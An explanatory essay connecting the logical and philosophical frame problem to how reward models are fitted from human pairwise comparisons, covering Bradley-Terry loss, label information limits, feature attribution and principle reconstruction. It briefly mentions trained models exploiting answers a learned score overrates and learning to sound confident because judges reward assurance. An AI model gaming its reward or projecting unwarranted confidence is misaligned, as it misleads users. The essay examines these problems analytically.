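# The frame problem and learning rewards from human comparisons

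## What the frame problem is, and how rewards are learned from comparisons

The frame problem began in artificial intelligence (AI) in 1969 as the logical difficulty of describing what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves unchanged. Philosophers of mind later gave the same name to the broader question of how a reasoner can act on what is relevant to its situation without first considering everything that isn't. Reward learning from human comparisons is a much newer engineering practice. Developers show people pairs of outputs from an AI system, record which output each person prefers, fit a scoring function to those choices, and train the system to score well. The two subjects are connected because a person who chooses between two outputs has already sorted what matters from what doesn't, but the record shows only which output they preferred.

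In the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert describes asking two chatbots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and ChatGPT, for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish in February 2025. One poem is in rhymed couplets and ends on love and grace. The other rhymes only on alternate lines and mentions fish flakes, a toy castle and a three-second memory. If a reader preferred the couplets, a preference dataset would hold the request, the two poems and a label showing which one the reader chose. The reader may have liked the rhymes, found the memory joke stale, or favored the poem at the top of the screen. The dataset wouldn't show what change to the poems would have reversed the choice, or whether the reader would stand by the reason for it after thinking it over.

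### The frame problem in logic

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who were trying to make computers reason about action by formal deduction, posed the original puzzle, the technical frame problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* explains it with two actions, painting and moving. A designer writes one rule for the effect of each:

- Paint(x, c) makes Colour(x, c) true: paint object x in colour c, and x has that colour.
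- Move(x, p) makes Position(x, p) true: move object x to place p, and x is there.

Object A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but the two rules imply only that it is in the garden. The painting rule implies that A is blue straight after the painting, but neither rule rules out that moving an object changes its colour. A conclusion follows deductively only if it holds in every world where the premises are true, and both rules are true in a world where objects turn green whenever someone carries them outdoors.

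The obvious fix is to add the missing facts as rules, which logicians call frame axioms. For example, an object keeps its colour when someone moves it, and it keeps its position when someone paints it. The right conclusion then follows, but the number of axioms grows quickly. M actions and N properties make MN pairs, and since most actions leave most properties unchanged, nearly every pair needs its own axiom. A household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need almost 100,000 of them. In their lecture slides *Actions*, Brachman and Levesque (2005) include the election of a new Prime Minister of Canada among the events that do not change an object's colour. They estimate that about twice as many axioms as pairs are needed, presumably because a designer has to cover both true properties that stay true and false ones that stay false.

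Designers wanted a single general rule, known as the common sense law of inertia, that an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express this rule because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that a new premise can add conclusions but never remove one. The law of inertia has an open-ended set of exceptions. For example, if the mover drops A into a pot of paint, the reasoner must withdraw its earlier conclusion about A's colour.

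The computer scientist Raymond Reiter proposed two ways around this. His "frame default" of 1980 is a rule of inference that concludes an object will keep a property after an action unless something else that can be derived contradicts this. Lifschitz's *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* recounts how badly the idea fared at first. Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a counterexample to a close relative of it, the Yale shooting problem, in which somebody loads a gun, waits, and fires it at a man named Fred. A formalism that only minimizes unexplained changes permits the intended story, in which Fred dies, but also one in which the gun becomes unloaded for no reason during the wait and Fred lives. Confidence in defaults fell, then recovered when researchers found that rules in the programming language Prolog already behaved much like Reiter's defaults. Fast software for such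 reasoning followed, and by 2001 engineers had used the frame default in a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still maneuver with parts of its control system broken.

Reiter's other solution stays inside classical logic. Instead of one axiom for each pair of action and property, the designer writes one axiom for each property, covering all the ways in which it can change. For colour, writing $do(a,s)$ for the situation that results from doing action $a$ in situation $s$, it would read:

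$$\text{Colour}(x,c,do(a,s)) \;\equiv\; a=\text{Paint}(x,c)\;\lor\;\big(\text{Colour}(x,c,s)\land\neg\exists c'\,[\,c'\neq c\land a=\text{Paint}(x,c')\,]\big)$$

In words, an object has colour c after an action exactly when the action was painting it c, or it already had colour c and the action was not painting it something else. Moving is not painting, so A stays blue. This assumes that the designer has listed every cause of a change in colour, and the pot of paint shows how easy it is to miss one. In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) calls axioms of this kind "hugely and implausibly bold".

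Even so, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the technical problem "more-or-less solved", which seems fair if the claim is limited to what the solutions do. They keep track of what an action changes and what it leaves the same, but each starts from a list of properties and effects that a person still has to choose and write down.

### The philosophers' wider problem

Philosophers focused on that remaining decision. Their standard example is a robot that makes tea. The robot stores its beliefs as a long list of sentences about where the cup is, how warm the room is, what the date is and what colour the teapot is. When it takes the cup out of the cupboard, it must update the list. The cup has moved and the room is no warmer, but if a spoon was in the cup, the spoon has moved too.

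A robot with a short list of beliefs could check every one after each action, but a robot with anything like as many beliefs as a human would have to search an enormous database each time it turned a motor. McDermott described the usual engineering answer as letting sleeping dogs lie, which means updating only the few beliefs that the action plainly affects. This saves time but misses less obvious effects, such as the one on the spoon. The harder question is how the robot could know that it had found all the consequences that matter, so that it could safely assume nothing else had changed.

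The robot can't simply be told to consider only what is relevant, because relevance depends on the task. Removing the cup matters for making tea because the cup can now be filled, and for cleaning the cupboard because it leaves a patch of shelf bare. The relevance problem is how a reasoner picks out what is relevant to a situation when anything might be. Jerry Fodor and Hubert Dreyfus, the two philosophers who pressed this problem hardest, both doubted that the rules of classical AI could solve it.

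The technical frame problem and the relevance problem are different, and people who conflate them often talk past each other. The technical problem concerns formulas and the non-effects of actions. The relevance problem need not involve logic, and it arises as much in choosing a theory or drawing an analogy as in moving a cup. Lormand describes the philosophers' objections as "merely superficially related" to the original problem, and reports that McDermott and Hayes objected to the borrowing of its name. Daniel Dennett admitted that he had appropriated the name, but maintained that AI researchers had stumbled on a deep problem that generations of philosophers had overlooked.

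The distinction matters in practice for reward learning. A modern reward model is a neural network with no list of sentences to update after each action, so the tea-making robot's problem does not directly apply. The need to select what is relevant may still apply, because any two outputs differ in countless ways and the model has to learn which few influenced the person's choice.

### How a reward model learns from choices

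Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. It works well where someone can write the reward down, as with the score in a video game. But nobody knows how to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of a robot's sensor readings, although most people can recognize one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore learned the reward from people's judgments and scaled the approach up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a game-playing program. For each pair, they could choose the clip they preferred, call the two equally good, or say they could not compare them, which typically took three to five seconds. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

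Each judgment became a comparison label, which recorded the option the person chose but not why. A tie counted as an even split between the two options. Pairs that a contractor marked as impossible to compare were left out, which is unfortunate here because that mark was the contractor's only way to signal that the choice was not simply a matter of better and worse.

Developers adopted the same recipe for language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes three steps. First, hired labelers write example answers, which the model learns to imitate. Labelers then rank several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. Finally, the developers use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the reward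 model. The labelers also ticked boxes for particular faults, such as hallucination or harmful advice, but the formula for training the reward model uses only the comparisons.

That formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each option a hidden score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at

$$P(A \succ B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

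Equivalently, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal $r_A - r_B$. If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises that to about 73%, and a three-point lead to about 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other.

Fitting the reward model means finding scores under which the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible, the method of maximum likelihood. As Lambert shows, this amounts to minimizing, on average over the dataset, the loss

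$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Suppose the network already scores the chosen answer two points higher. The loss is then 0.13 and the network barely changes. If it scores the rejected answer two points higher, the loss is 2.13 and training pushes the two scores hard toward each other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes the whole procedure as "logistic regression on reward differences".

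The fitted score then replaces the human judge. During the last step the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the InstructGPT work the quantity to be raised was, leaving aside an optional extra term,

$$r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{0}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$, and $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ the probability it gave before this step began. The second term penalizes the model for drifting far from where it started. The developers added it because a system that pursues a learned score too hard tends to find answers that the score overrates.

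The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still calls the Bradley-Terry loss the most common objective for reward models. One alternative is to train reward models on whether a final answer is correct, but this requires a question with a correct answer, and the goldfish poems have none.

### How much one label can hold

A choice between two options has two possible outcomes, and this caps what anyone can learn from it. If A wins with probability $p$, the uncertainty about the outcome, its entropy, is

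$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p=\tfrac12$. An observation can never convey more information about its causes than its own entropy, so one label conveys at most one bit about everything that produced it: the judge's values, what the judge was attending to, and the order in which the answers appeared. Graded answers, the subject of *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), raise the cap a little. Five grades allow about 2.3 bits, still with no reason attached.

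Real labels convey much less information than the cap. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. If they judged independently and every pair was equally contentious, each labeler sided with the majority view about 84% of the time, and one label conveyed roughly 0.36 of a bit about what that view was. If some pairs were more contentious than others, the figure changes, but it stays below half a bit as long as the labelers judged independently.

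Rankings also carry little information. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine yields 36 comparisons. These are far from independent, because a labeler who puts A above B and B above C has also put A above C. A strict ranking of nine answers holds at most 18.5 bits. Even if all 33,000 prompts in the reward model's training set had come with nine ranked answers, the labels would have held about 76 kilobytes, while the reward model had six billion adjustable numbers. Such a network must have learned most of the distinctions it can make in a text before it saw any labels.

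The cap on information per label slows learning, but it doesn't prove that labels are too poor to reveal what people care about. If exactly one of 1,000 candidate features decided every choice, ten perfectly informative labels could in principle identify it, since $2^{10}=1024$. A developer can compensate for the cap by collecting more data. A more worrying problem is that a label can lack information without this being apparent. A judge who cannot tell two answers apart and flips a coin produces labels with a full bit of entropy and no information about the answers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves more generally that a label can be as random as possible while carrying arbitrarily little information about the difference in reward. The Bradley-Terry model treats an even split as equal value, although one answer may be much better in a way that the judges failed to see.

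Another limit is that the formula uses only the difference between two scores. Adding ten points to every score leaves each predicted probability unchanged, and so does adding ten points only to the answers to one prompt. The labels therefore determine how far apart the scores of two answers to the same prompt are, but not how good either answer is.

The same subtraction removes whatever the two options share. Call any describable property of an option a feature, and suppose for simplicity that the score is a weighted sum of features, $r(y)=\sum_k w_k\,\phi_k(y)$, where $\phi_k(y)$ measures how much of feature $k$ the answer has. Then

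$$r(A)-r(B)=\sum_k w_k\,\big(\phi_k(A)-\phi_k(B)\big).$$

If A and B have the same amount of feature $k$, its weight cancels out, so the choice between them gives no information about that weight. Both goldfish poems have twelve lines, so choosing between them can't show whether the reader likes short poems. The same is true of anything both answers get equally right, even if the reader cares a great deal about it.

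Features that do differ have the opposite trouble. For the weighted sum, one step of training on a pair in which the judge chose A changes each weight in proportion to

$$\big(1-P(A\succ B)\big)\,\big(\phi_k(A)-\phi_k(B)\big).$$

When the judge prefers A to B, every feature that A has more of gains weight, even if the judge didn't care about it or see it. The learner can't tell from a single pair which of these features mattered, so it has to rely on other pairs or its prior assumptions to reduce the weight of the irrelevant ones.

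### Noticed, decisive and reward-relevant features

In everyday talk, "what the choice was based on" can mean several different things. Suppose someone who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot which painkiller to use for a sore knee. Answer A briskly and confidently recommends ibuprofen but misspells the word. Answer B recommends paracetamol, spells it correctly, and hedges a fair amount. Taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of serious bleeding, and paracetamol is usually safer. The judge, who has no medical training and about a minute to decide, picks A.

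The misspelling was a noticed feature, one that the judge took in while choosing, but correcting it would not have changed the label. The assured tone was a decisive feature, one that made a difference to the label actually given. The judge did not notice the tone as such, but would have picked B if A had hedged as much as B. Safety alongside warfarin did not affect the choice, because the judge did not know to check it. It is still a reward-relevant feature, one that would make a difference to the person's considered judgment with full information and time. If told about the bleeding risk, the same judge would switch to B at once, and would not want the tone or the spelling to count at all against that risk.

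The example is invented, but people who work with such data know the pattern. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that a labeler may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. Xing observes that judges with limited time attend to what is easy to check, such as fluency, length, format and confidence, and can miss what takes effort to verify.

Often a single feature is noticed, decisive and reward-relevant, as when a judge sees that an answer gets a date wrong, rejects it for that reason and would do so again on reflection. But the definition of "decisive" doesn't always pick out a feature. If A is both more assured and much longer, and either advantage would have been enough to win, then removing just one of them doesn't change the label. A test that changes one feature at a time would therefore find neither decisive. Such cases are probably common in real choices, so the question of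 which feature was decisive may have no clear answer for a single label, even when it has one for a thousand labels.

Training on the judge's label raises the weight on an assured tone, on recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, and on the misspelling. Other pairs will soon correct the weight on the misspelling, since misspelled answers mostly lose. But if assured answers keep winning because judges respond to assurance, every new batch of labels will reinforce the weight on tone. Assurance is then a spurious feature, meaning that it correlates with the preferred option in the data without being reward-relevant. A language model trained to raise the score will learn to sound sure of itself.

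Comparison labels encode the decisive features, which by definition are the ones that shape the labels. A reward model used only to predict the next label needs only these, but one that will be used to train another system needs the reward-relevant features. Noticed features matter because a judge can hardly give a reward-relevant feature its due weight without noticing it. Whether a learner can recover the reward-relevant features from comparisons depends on how closely the three sets of features match in practice, and on what the learner can do where they differ.

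There are five main views. The most optimistic is that enough comparisons reveal what matters, because over many varied pairs the irrelevant differences cancel out and the relevant ones keep predicting the choice. The opposing view, in the spirit of Fodor and Dreyfus, is that no finite number of comparisons can settle what is relevant, because relevance depends on context. A third view is that labels record what people noticed, so a reward model fitted to them learns the judges' blind spots as well as their values. A fourth, based on the law of inertia, is that whatever an instruction or reward doesn't mention should stay as it is. The last is that people should be asked which features matter, since a direct answer can supply information that a choice leaves out.

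## The view that enough comparisons reveal what matters

On the most optimistic view, we don't need a separate theory of relevance. A feature is relevant to a choice to the extent that changing it changes what people choose, and anyone with enough labels can measure that. Over thousands of varied pairs, the chosen option will have more of an irrelevant feature about as often as the rejected option will. The weight a learner fits to each feature therefore measures its relevance, and a weight of zero shows that the feature is irrelevant.

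If this works, it answers the relevance problem without anyone having to decide in advance which facts to ignore, as the designer of the tea-making robot had to. The developer lists length along with the other features, and if people's choices don't depend on length, its weight comes out near zero. The approach also handles answers that have two advantages, either of which would have been enough to win, because across many labels each advantage raises the log-odds of winning by a definite amount.

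### Solving for the weights

Suppose that judges' true weights for accuracy, length and citations are 2, 0 and 1. A developer who doesn't know these weights shows the judges three kinds of pair. Each row of the table gives A's lead over B on the three features, in that order.

| A's lead (accuracy, length, citations) | Log-odds of choosing A | Share of judges choosing A |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | 2 | 88% |
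| (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 50% |
| (1, 1, −1) | 1 | 73% |

The developer sees only the last column and works backwards. A choice rate of 88% means log-odds of 2, so accuracy has a weight of 2. An even split means log-odds of 0, so length has a weight of 0. The remaining pair gives

$$w_{\text{acc}}+w_{\text{len}}-w_{\text{cit}}=2+0-w_{\text{cit}}=1,$$

so citations have a weight of 1.

In practice, the developer estimates choice rates from a limited number of labels. With $n$ labels and a choice rate of $p$, the standard error of the log-odds is about $1/\sqrt{np(1-p)}$, or 0.1 for 400 labels split evenly. The estimated weight on length would then usually fall within 0.2 of zero, and the developer could conclude that an extra unit of length changes the choice rate by at most five percentage points. The estimate for citations combines the errors of all three rows, so with 400 labels per row its standard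 error is about 0.22, which is small enough to distinguish a weight of 1 from a weight of 0. Halving any of these errors requires four times as many labels.

A weight also depends on the unit of measurement, since a weight per word will be far smaller than a weight per page. *DSArena* (2026), a comparison of AI agents that analyze data, deals with this by dividing each difference by its standard deviation across all 2,038 comparisons. Its regressions fit nine measured features, first separately and then together. One additional term accounts for which agents wrote the two analyses. Another accounts for any tendency to pick the analysis in position A, so a habit like favoring the poem at the top of the screen doesn't distort the other weights.

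Weights fitted to human comparisons already affect how people rank chatbots. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard built from visitors' votes between pairs of answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) reports that the ranking changed when the regression controlled for length and markdown formatting.

### What the solution assumes

In principle the developer doesn't even need a list of features. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) explains that if judges follow the Bradley-Terry model and can see everything about the options, the full set of choice probabilities determines every option's total score, up to a constant added to all of them. If one option is used as a reference, the log-odds of choosing any other option over it give the difference between their scores, so a thousand options would need only 999 choice rates. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change which behavior scores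 best, so the comparisons also determine the best behavior. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) also finds that comparisons are enough to identify the best behavior in a fixed environment, but proves that a very wide range of data, including comparisons, is too ambiguous to transfer a reward to a new environment.

But nobody can collect a choice rate for every possible answer, so a learner has to generalize from the pairs people judged to the pairs they didn't. Features make this possible. With three features, the learner needs only three well-chosen kinds of pair, however many answers there are. This depends on the features being the right ones and varying independently, and on judges responding to them consistently.

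If the list of features leaves out citations, their effect ends up in the weights of whatever tends to accompany them, or looks like noise. Theoretical work usually assumes that the relevant features are already known. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (2024) takes a "known and fixed feature map" as given and suggests building one from a pretrained language model, so what counts as relevant then depends on that model's earlier training. The features also have to combine in the way the formula assumes. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) proves that when preferences are not linear, fitting a linear model can mislead about which criteria matter most. For example, if judges want three citations and don't care about a fourth, the fitted weight depends on how many citations the answers happened to have. The paper's own algorithm allows any pattern in which more of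 a criterion never hurts. That suits accuracy better than length, since an answer can easily be too long.

The three pairs in the worked example were chosen so that the features varied independently. If the longer answer had always been more accurate by the same margin, the labels would have determined only the sum of the weights on length and accuracy. In real data, features are usually partly correlated. Arena's *sentiment control*, a later analysis of tone on the same leaderboard, warns that its results are observational and that a positive tone may be correlated with better answers.

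Consistency is hard to secure because datasets pool the labels of many judges. Suppose half the judges are indifferent between two answers and the other half favor A by ten points of log-odds. A wins 75% of the votes, the same share it would win if every judge favored it by 1.1 points. The two populations produce the same pooled labels, although the average lead for A is 5 points in the first and 1.1 in the second. More generally, *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) states that the fitted reward converges on the true one as comparisons from a single annotator accumulate, but that when annotators differ, no algorithm can recover their average reward for every possible population, even from infinite data.

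### Finding the features in the data

In the worked example, the developer already had a list of three features. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, tried to get such a list from the data. They converted each answer into an embedding, a vector of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's vector from the other's. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This is a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active features at a time. They allowed 32 features per dataset, with about four active for any one pair. The sign of a feature shows which answer has more of it.

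A language model then wrote a short description of each feature, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs on which the feature was strongly active. A second model applied the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the feature only if these judgments correlated significantly with its actual values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features passed. The researchers then regressed people's choices on each feature, holding the difference in length constant.

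They did this for seven datasets, including LMArena (the later name of Chatbot Arena), comments from Reddit, and HH-RLHF, a collection of judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness. They first removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding, because correctness may dominate those choices and embeddings are unlikely to capture it. The results therefore provide little information about accuracy, which had the largest weight in the worked example.

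A few features captured most of what could be predicted about annotators' choices. Averaged over five of the datasets, predictions from the sparse features achieved 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. An earlier workshop version, *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the signal that embeddings could predict. To check the features, Movva and colleagues compared them with reasons that annotators had written for some of their choices. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, against 33% for four inactive features picked at random.

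This supports the optimistic view. If a few preferences, each of which fits in a sentence, mostly explain a large body of choices, selecting what is relevant looks much less like the endless search that worried the philosophers. But the results vary widely around the average. The sparse features achieved 93% of the reward model's improvement on LMArena and only 30% on HH-RLHF, where most of the improvement came from something the 32 features don't capture.

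The most persuasive result is an experiment in which a feature's weight showed the researchers which labels to change and roughly what effect the change would have. The feature with the largest effect on LMArena was refusing the user's request, which lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. Where this feature was strongest, one answer typically declined a toxic request, the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe one. The researchers reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where the feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. Accuracy on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a standard test, rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing scores 25%, with no measurable loss on the other parts of the test.

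A developer can also make the weights part of the reward model. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of sparse features. They then edited the weights on safety-related features directly, which shifted scores on the target data and had little effect on other scores.

However, the LMArena weight measured what was relevant to the voters' choices, and refusal decided many of them. This doesn't show that the voters would stand by those choices on reflection, or that a developer should want a model trained on them. It was the researchers who decided to reverse the labels, and more votes of the same kind would only have made the original weight more precise.

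Another of their findings is a bigger problem for the idea that a weight measures relevance. In Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations about values, an answer that emphasized environmental sustainability was 34 points less likely to win. The annotators probably didn't dislike environmentalism, since 75% of them described themselves as politically center or left-leaning. After reading the examples, the researchers concluded that sustainability had nothing to do with what the users had asked, so the feature had a large weight because it was irrelevant. A reward model that learned this weight could penalize sustainability even in an answer about cutting a household's emissions.

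A defender of the view can reply that judges were penalizing "brings up sustainability when nobody asked", a feature missing from the list. If it were added, the weight on sustainability itself might well fall to zero. I think this reply is right, but it makes the result depend on a person or a learning procedure finding the better feature. Movva and colleagues' features compare the two answers without looking at the prompt, so they could not capture this one. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a partial remedy, sorting the data by topic and checking whether people's choices reward or penalize a concept only where that makes sense or across the whole dataset.

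The same dataset shows that an average weight can hide disagreement. Annotators as a group strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. Fitting a separate weight for each annotator on this one feature improved predictions slightly.

### What a dataset is able to measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference about a feature is measurable only if the feature differs between the two answers in at least some pairs. It is expressed if the feature also predicts which answer annotators choose. Measurability depends only on the answers, so a developer can check it before paying for any labels.

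Two of the seven datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, show how much this matters. Annotators for both received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's developers drew answers from 21 language models, and these differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question. Community Alignment's developers asked one model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they brought up social justice or offered practical steps. So PRISM's comparisons reveal less about the values that guided its annotators' conversations, however carefully the annotators chose.

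The distinction limits the optimistic view because a weight of zero can mean either that a feature doesn't matter or that the comparisons never tested it. If length varies across many pairs and people still choose the longer answer about half the time, the zero is evidence that length doesn't matter to them. But if the two answers in a pair always have the same number of citations, the weight on citations cancels out, as the weight on length did for the two goldfish poems, and a learner that starts it at zero will leave it there. Standard errors would distinguish the two cases, since the error is 0.1 for length and infinite for citations. But only features on the list have standard errors, and a neural reward model outputs only a score.

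In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that the maximum-likelihood weights converge on the true ones if the true reward is linear. But they also show that a system trained to maximize the fitted score can do badly. A pessimistic version, which lowers an answer's score when the data leave that score uncertain, does better as long as the comparisons cover the relevant features. "Enough comparisons" must therefore mean enough that vary the features that matter, and whoever generates the answers needs some idea beforehand of what those features might be.

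### Different principles for the same labels

An earlier project, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024), tried to summarize labels in written principles. It reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model judges answers by it. Here, a language model looks at individual pairs and proposes principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The procedure groups similar proposals, keeps one from each group, tests how often each remaining principle agrees with the labels, and retains the best few. The final step tests whether a language model given only these principles can reproduce people's choices.

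Comparisons can often reveal the principles behind them. Researchers built 30 pairs from three arbitrary rules, including a preference for cats over dogs. GPT-3.5-Turbo agreed with 38% of the labels when asked for the better output, and with 87% when given principles recovered from the pairs. A harder test used human labels from the AlpacaEval dataset, with every label reversed. Principles drawn from 65 pairs raised GPT-4o's agreement on unseen pairs from 27% to 66%. With the original labels, the principles didn't help GPT-4o, which already agreed with most of those labels.

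Movva and colleagues compared the two methods on five datasets, using each method's top ten features per dataset. Of their own 50 features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, as did 28 of the 50 principles from the other method. The principles also did not include the LMArena voters' preference for unsafe answers. But they tended to be broader, and some predicted choices that the sparse features did not, so neither list was complete.

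Findeis and colleagues warn that when one constitution performs well, others usually would too. On AlpacaEval's original labels, their best-scoring constitution contained an instruction for the judge to prefer the response that "includes redundant information". Presumably few annotators were looking for redundancy, and the principle may have worked because it favors longer or more detailed answers.

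Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, give an example of two different explanations for the same labels. They ran the procedure on PRISM with two language models and got two sets of principles. One set favored understanding the user's concern, attention to relationships and staying in character. The other favored inviting the user to elaborate, advice on cash flow and regular maintenance. Their held-out accuracies were 65.7% and 66.0%, respectively.

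The researchers picked these two runs because their accuracies matched, so the example shows that this can happen, but not how often. With 400 test pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of more than two percentage points. Some of the 66% probably reflects what the language models already preferred rather than the principles, because the list of principles has no weights and applying it requires deciding what to do when two of them conflict. When Clifford and colleagues gave the same principles to a language model and to a simple majority vote among the principles, the two agreed on only 73% of pairs.

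Optimists can still reasonably reply that if two sets of principles would rank every possible pair of answers the same way, it doesn't matter which set a reward model has learned. If the two sets would rank some pair differently, labels on similar pairs will show which is closer to what people want. This is a reason to collect comparisons where the candidate sets differ, but it only works for sets that somebody has thought to compare. A set that nobody has proposed may fit every label collected so far and differ from the right one only on the unusual answers that a language model produces when it is trained to raise its score.

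## The view that comparisons cannot settle what is relevant

Two sets of principles can fit every label so far yet disagree about the next pair. Optimists attribute this to a shortage of data. On the opposing view, more data cannot solve the problem, because any finite set of comparisons is compatible with many accounts of what mattered to the judges, so choosing among them requires something other than the comparisons. The philosophical case for this view comes from Fodor and Dreyfus, although both were writing about reasoning machines rather than reward learning.

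### Fodor on the openness of relevance

Fodor's argument starts from a difference between seeing and thinking. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor (1985), in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, calls such a process encapsulated, meaning that it can use only the information in its own restricted database, whatever else the person knows. The blink reflex is another example. People blink when a friend jabs a finger toward their eye, even when they are sure the friend would never touch it.

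An encapsulated process has little or no relevance problem because it has so little to consider. Thinking has much more to consider. A chess player's move depends on whether the player wants to win, wants to lose or is just fooling around, and on what the player believes about the opponent's beliefs. Fodor argues that the higher the mental process, the more it combines information from seemingly unrelated subjects, much as scientific discovery does. No limit can be set in advance on what might turn out to matter. For example, religion seems irrelevant to a question about train times until the user mentions that they can't travel after sunset on a Friday.

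AI researchers had tried to manage this with scripts, frames and special-purpose heuristics, which supply the knowledge needed for standard situations. Fodor dismissed these as "jumped-up habits". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, he thought the lack of any fixed limit on what might be relevant was a fundamental barrier to any computational account of how people form beliefs. Reward learning faces a problem even on a much weaker conclusion, which also follows if Fodor is right, that developers can never safely assume their list of features is complete. A developer who fits weights only to accuracy, length and citations has in effect set the weight of everything else to zero.

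### Dreyfus's regress

One response is to use context to narrow down which facts are relevant. Marvin Minsky, who headed MIT's AI laboratory, suggested that programmers store descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, each listing the facts that normally matter there. He called these descriptions frames, but they have little in common with the frame axioms of logic. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, objects that the program would first have to recognize which situation it was in. It could recognize a birthday party from the candles and wrapped boxes only if it had already picked them out from details like the wallpaper and the number of chairs. Picking them out requires judging what is relevant, which would require another frame, and so on without end.

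Programmers in the 1960s and early 1970s avoided the regress by working in "micro-worlds", artificial situations in which they had decided beforehand which few features could matter. Dreyfus makes a similar complaint about the robots that Rodney Brooks, also at MIT, built to consult their sensors instead of an internal model. These robots had no description of the world to keep up to date, but they reacted only to a small, fixed set of features. Dreyfus thinks this "finesses" the frame problem without solving it, because the robots' responses stayed the same when what was relevant changed.

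The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998), a set of class notes on Dreyfus's work, gives an example from horse racing. A jockey's record is relevant to who will win, and goldenrod growing by the track normally isn't, unless the jockey is allergic to it. Someone could write a rule for that exception, but would then need more rules about when that rule applies. According to the notes, the AI researcher Douglas Lenat tried to write out rules for relevance, and the attempt failed after more than 1,000 of them.

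A comparison dataset resembles a micro-world because whoever generated the pairs of answers determined in advance, perhaps unintentionally, which preferences it could measure.

### Settling for good enough

People don't consider everything relevant either. Novice chess players overlook consequences they have all the information to work out. Herbert Simon, and later Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, developed accounts of reasoning that allow for limited time and computing power. A reasoner that sometimes stops too early is no worse than a human by this standard of bounded rationality. *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason*, a dissertation from the University of Maryland, argues that Fodor's pessimism depends on a standard of rationality that nobody could meet. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor models thinking on science, which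 is the work of a whole community over a very long time, and that ordinary common sense achieves far less.

Fodor answered that we still have to decide where to limit what we consider, and deciding that correctly is the original problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a search engine, which can take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions both "banana" and "mandolin". But the speed of the search doesn't explain how anyone could work out that bananas and mandolins were the things to look up.

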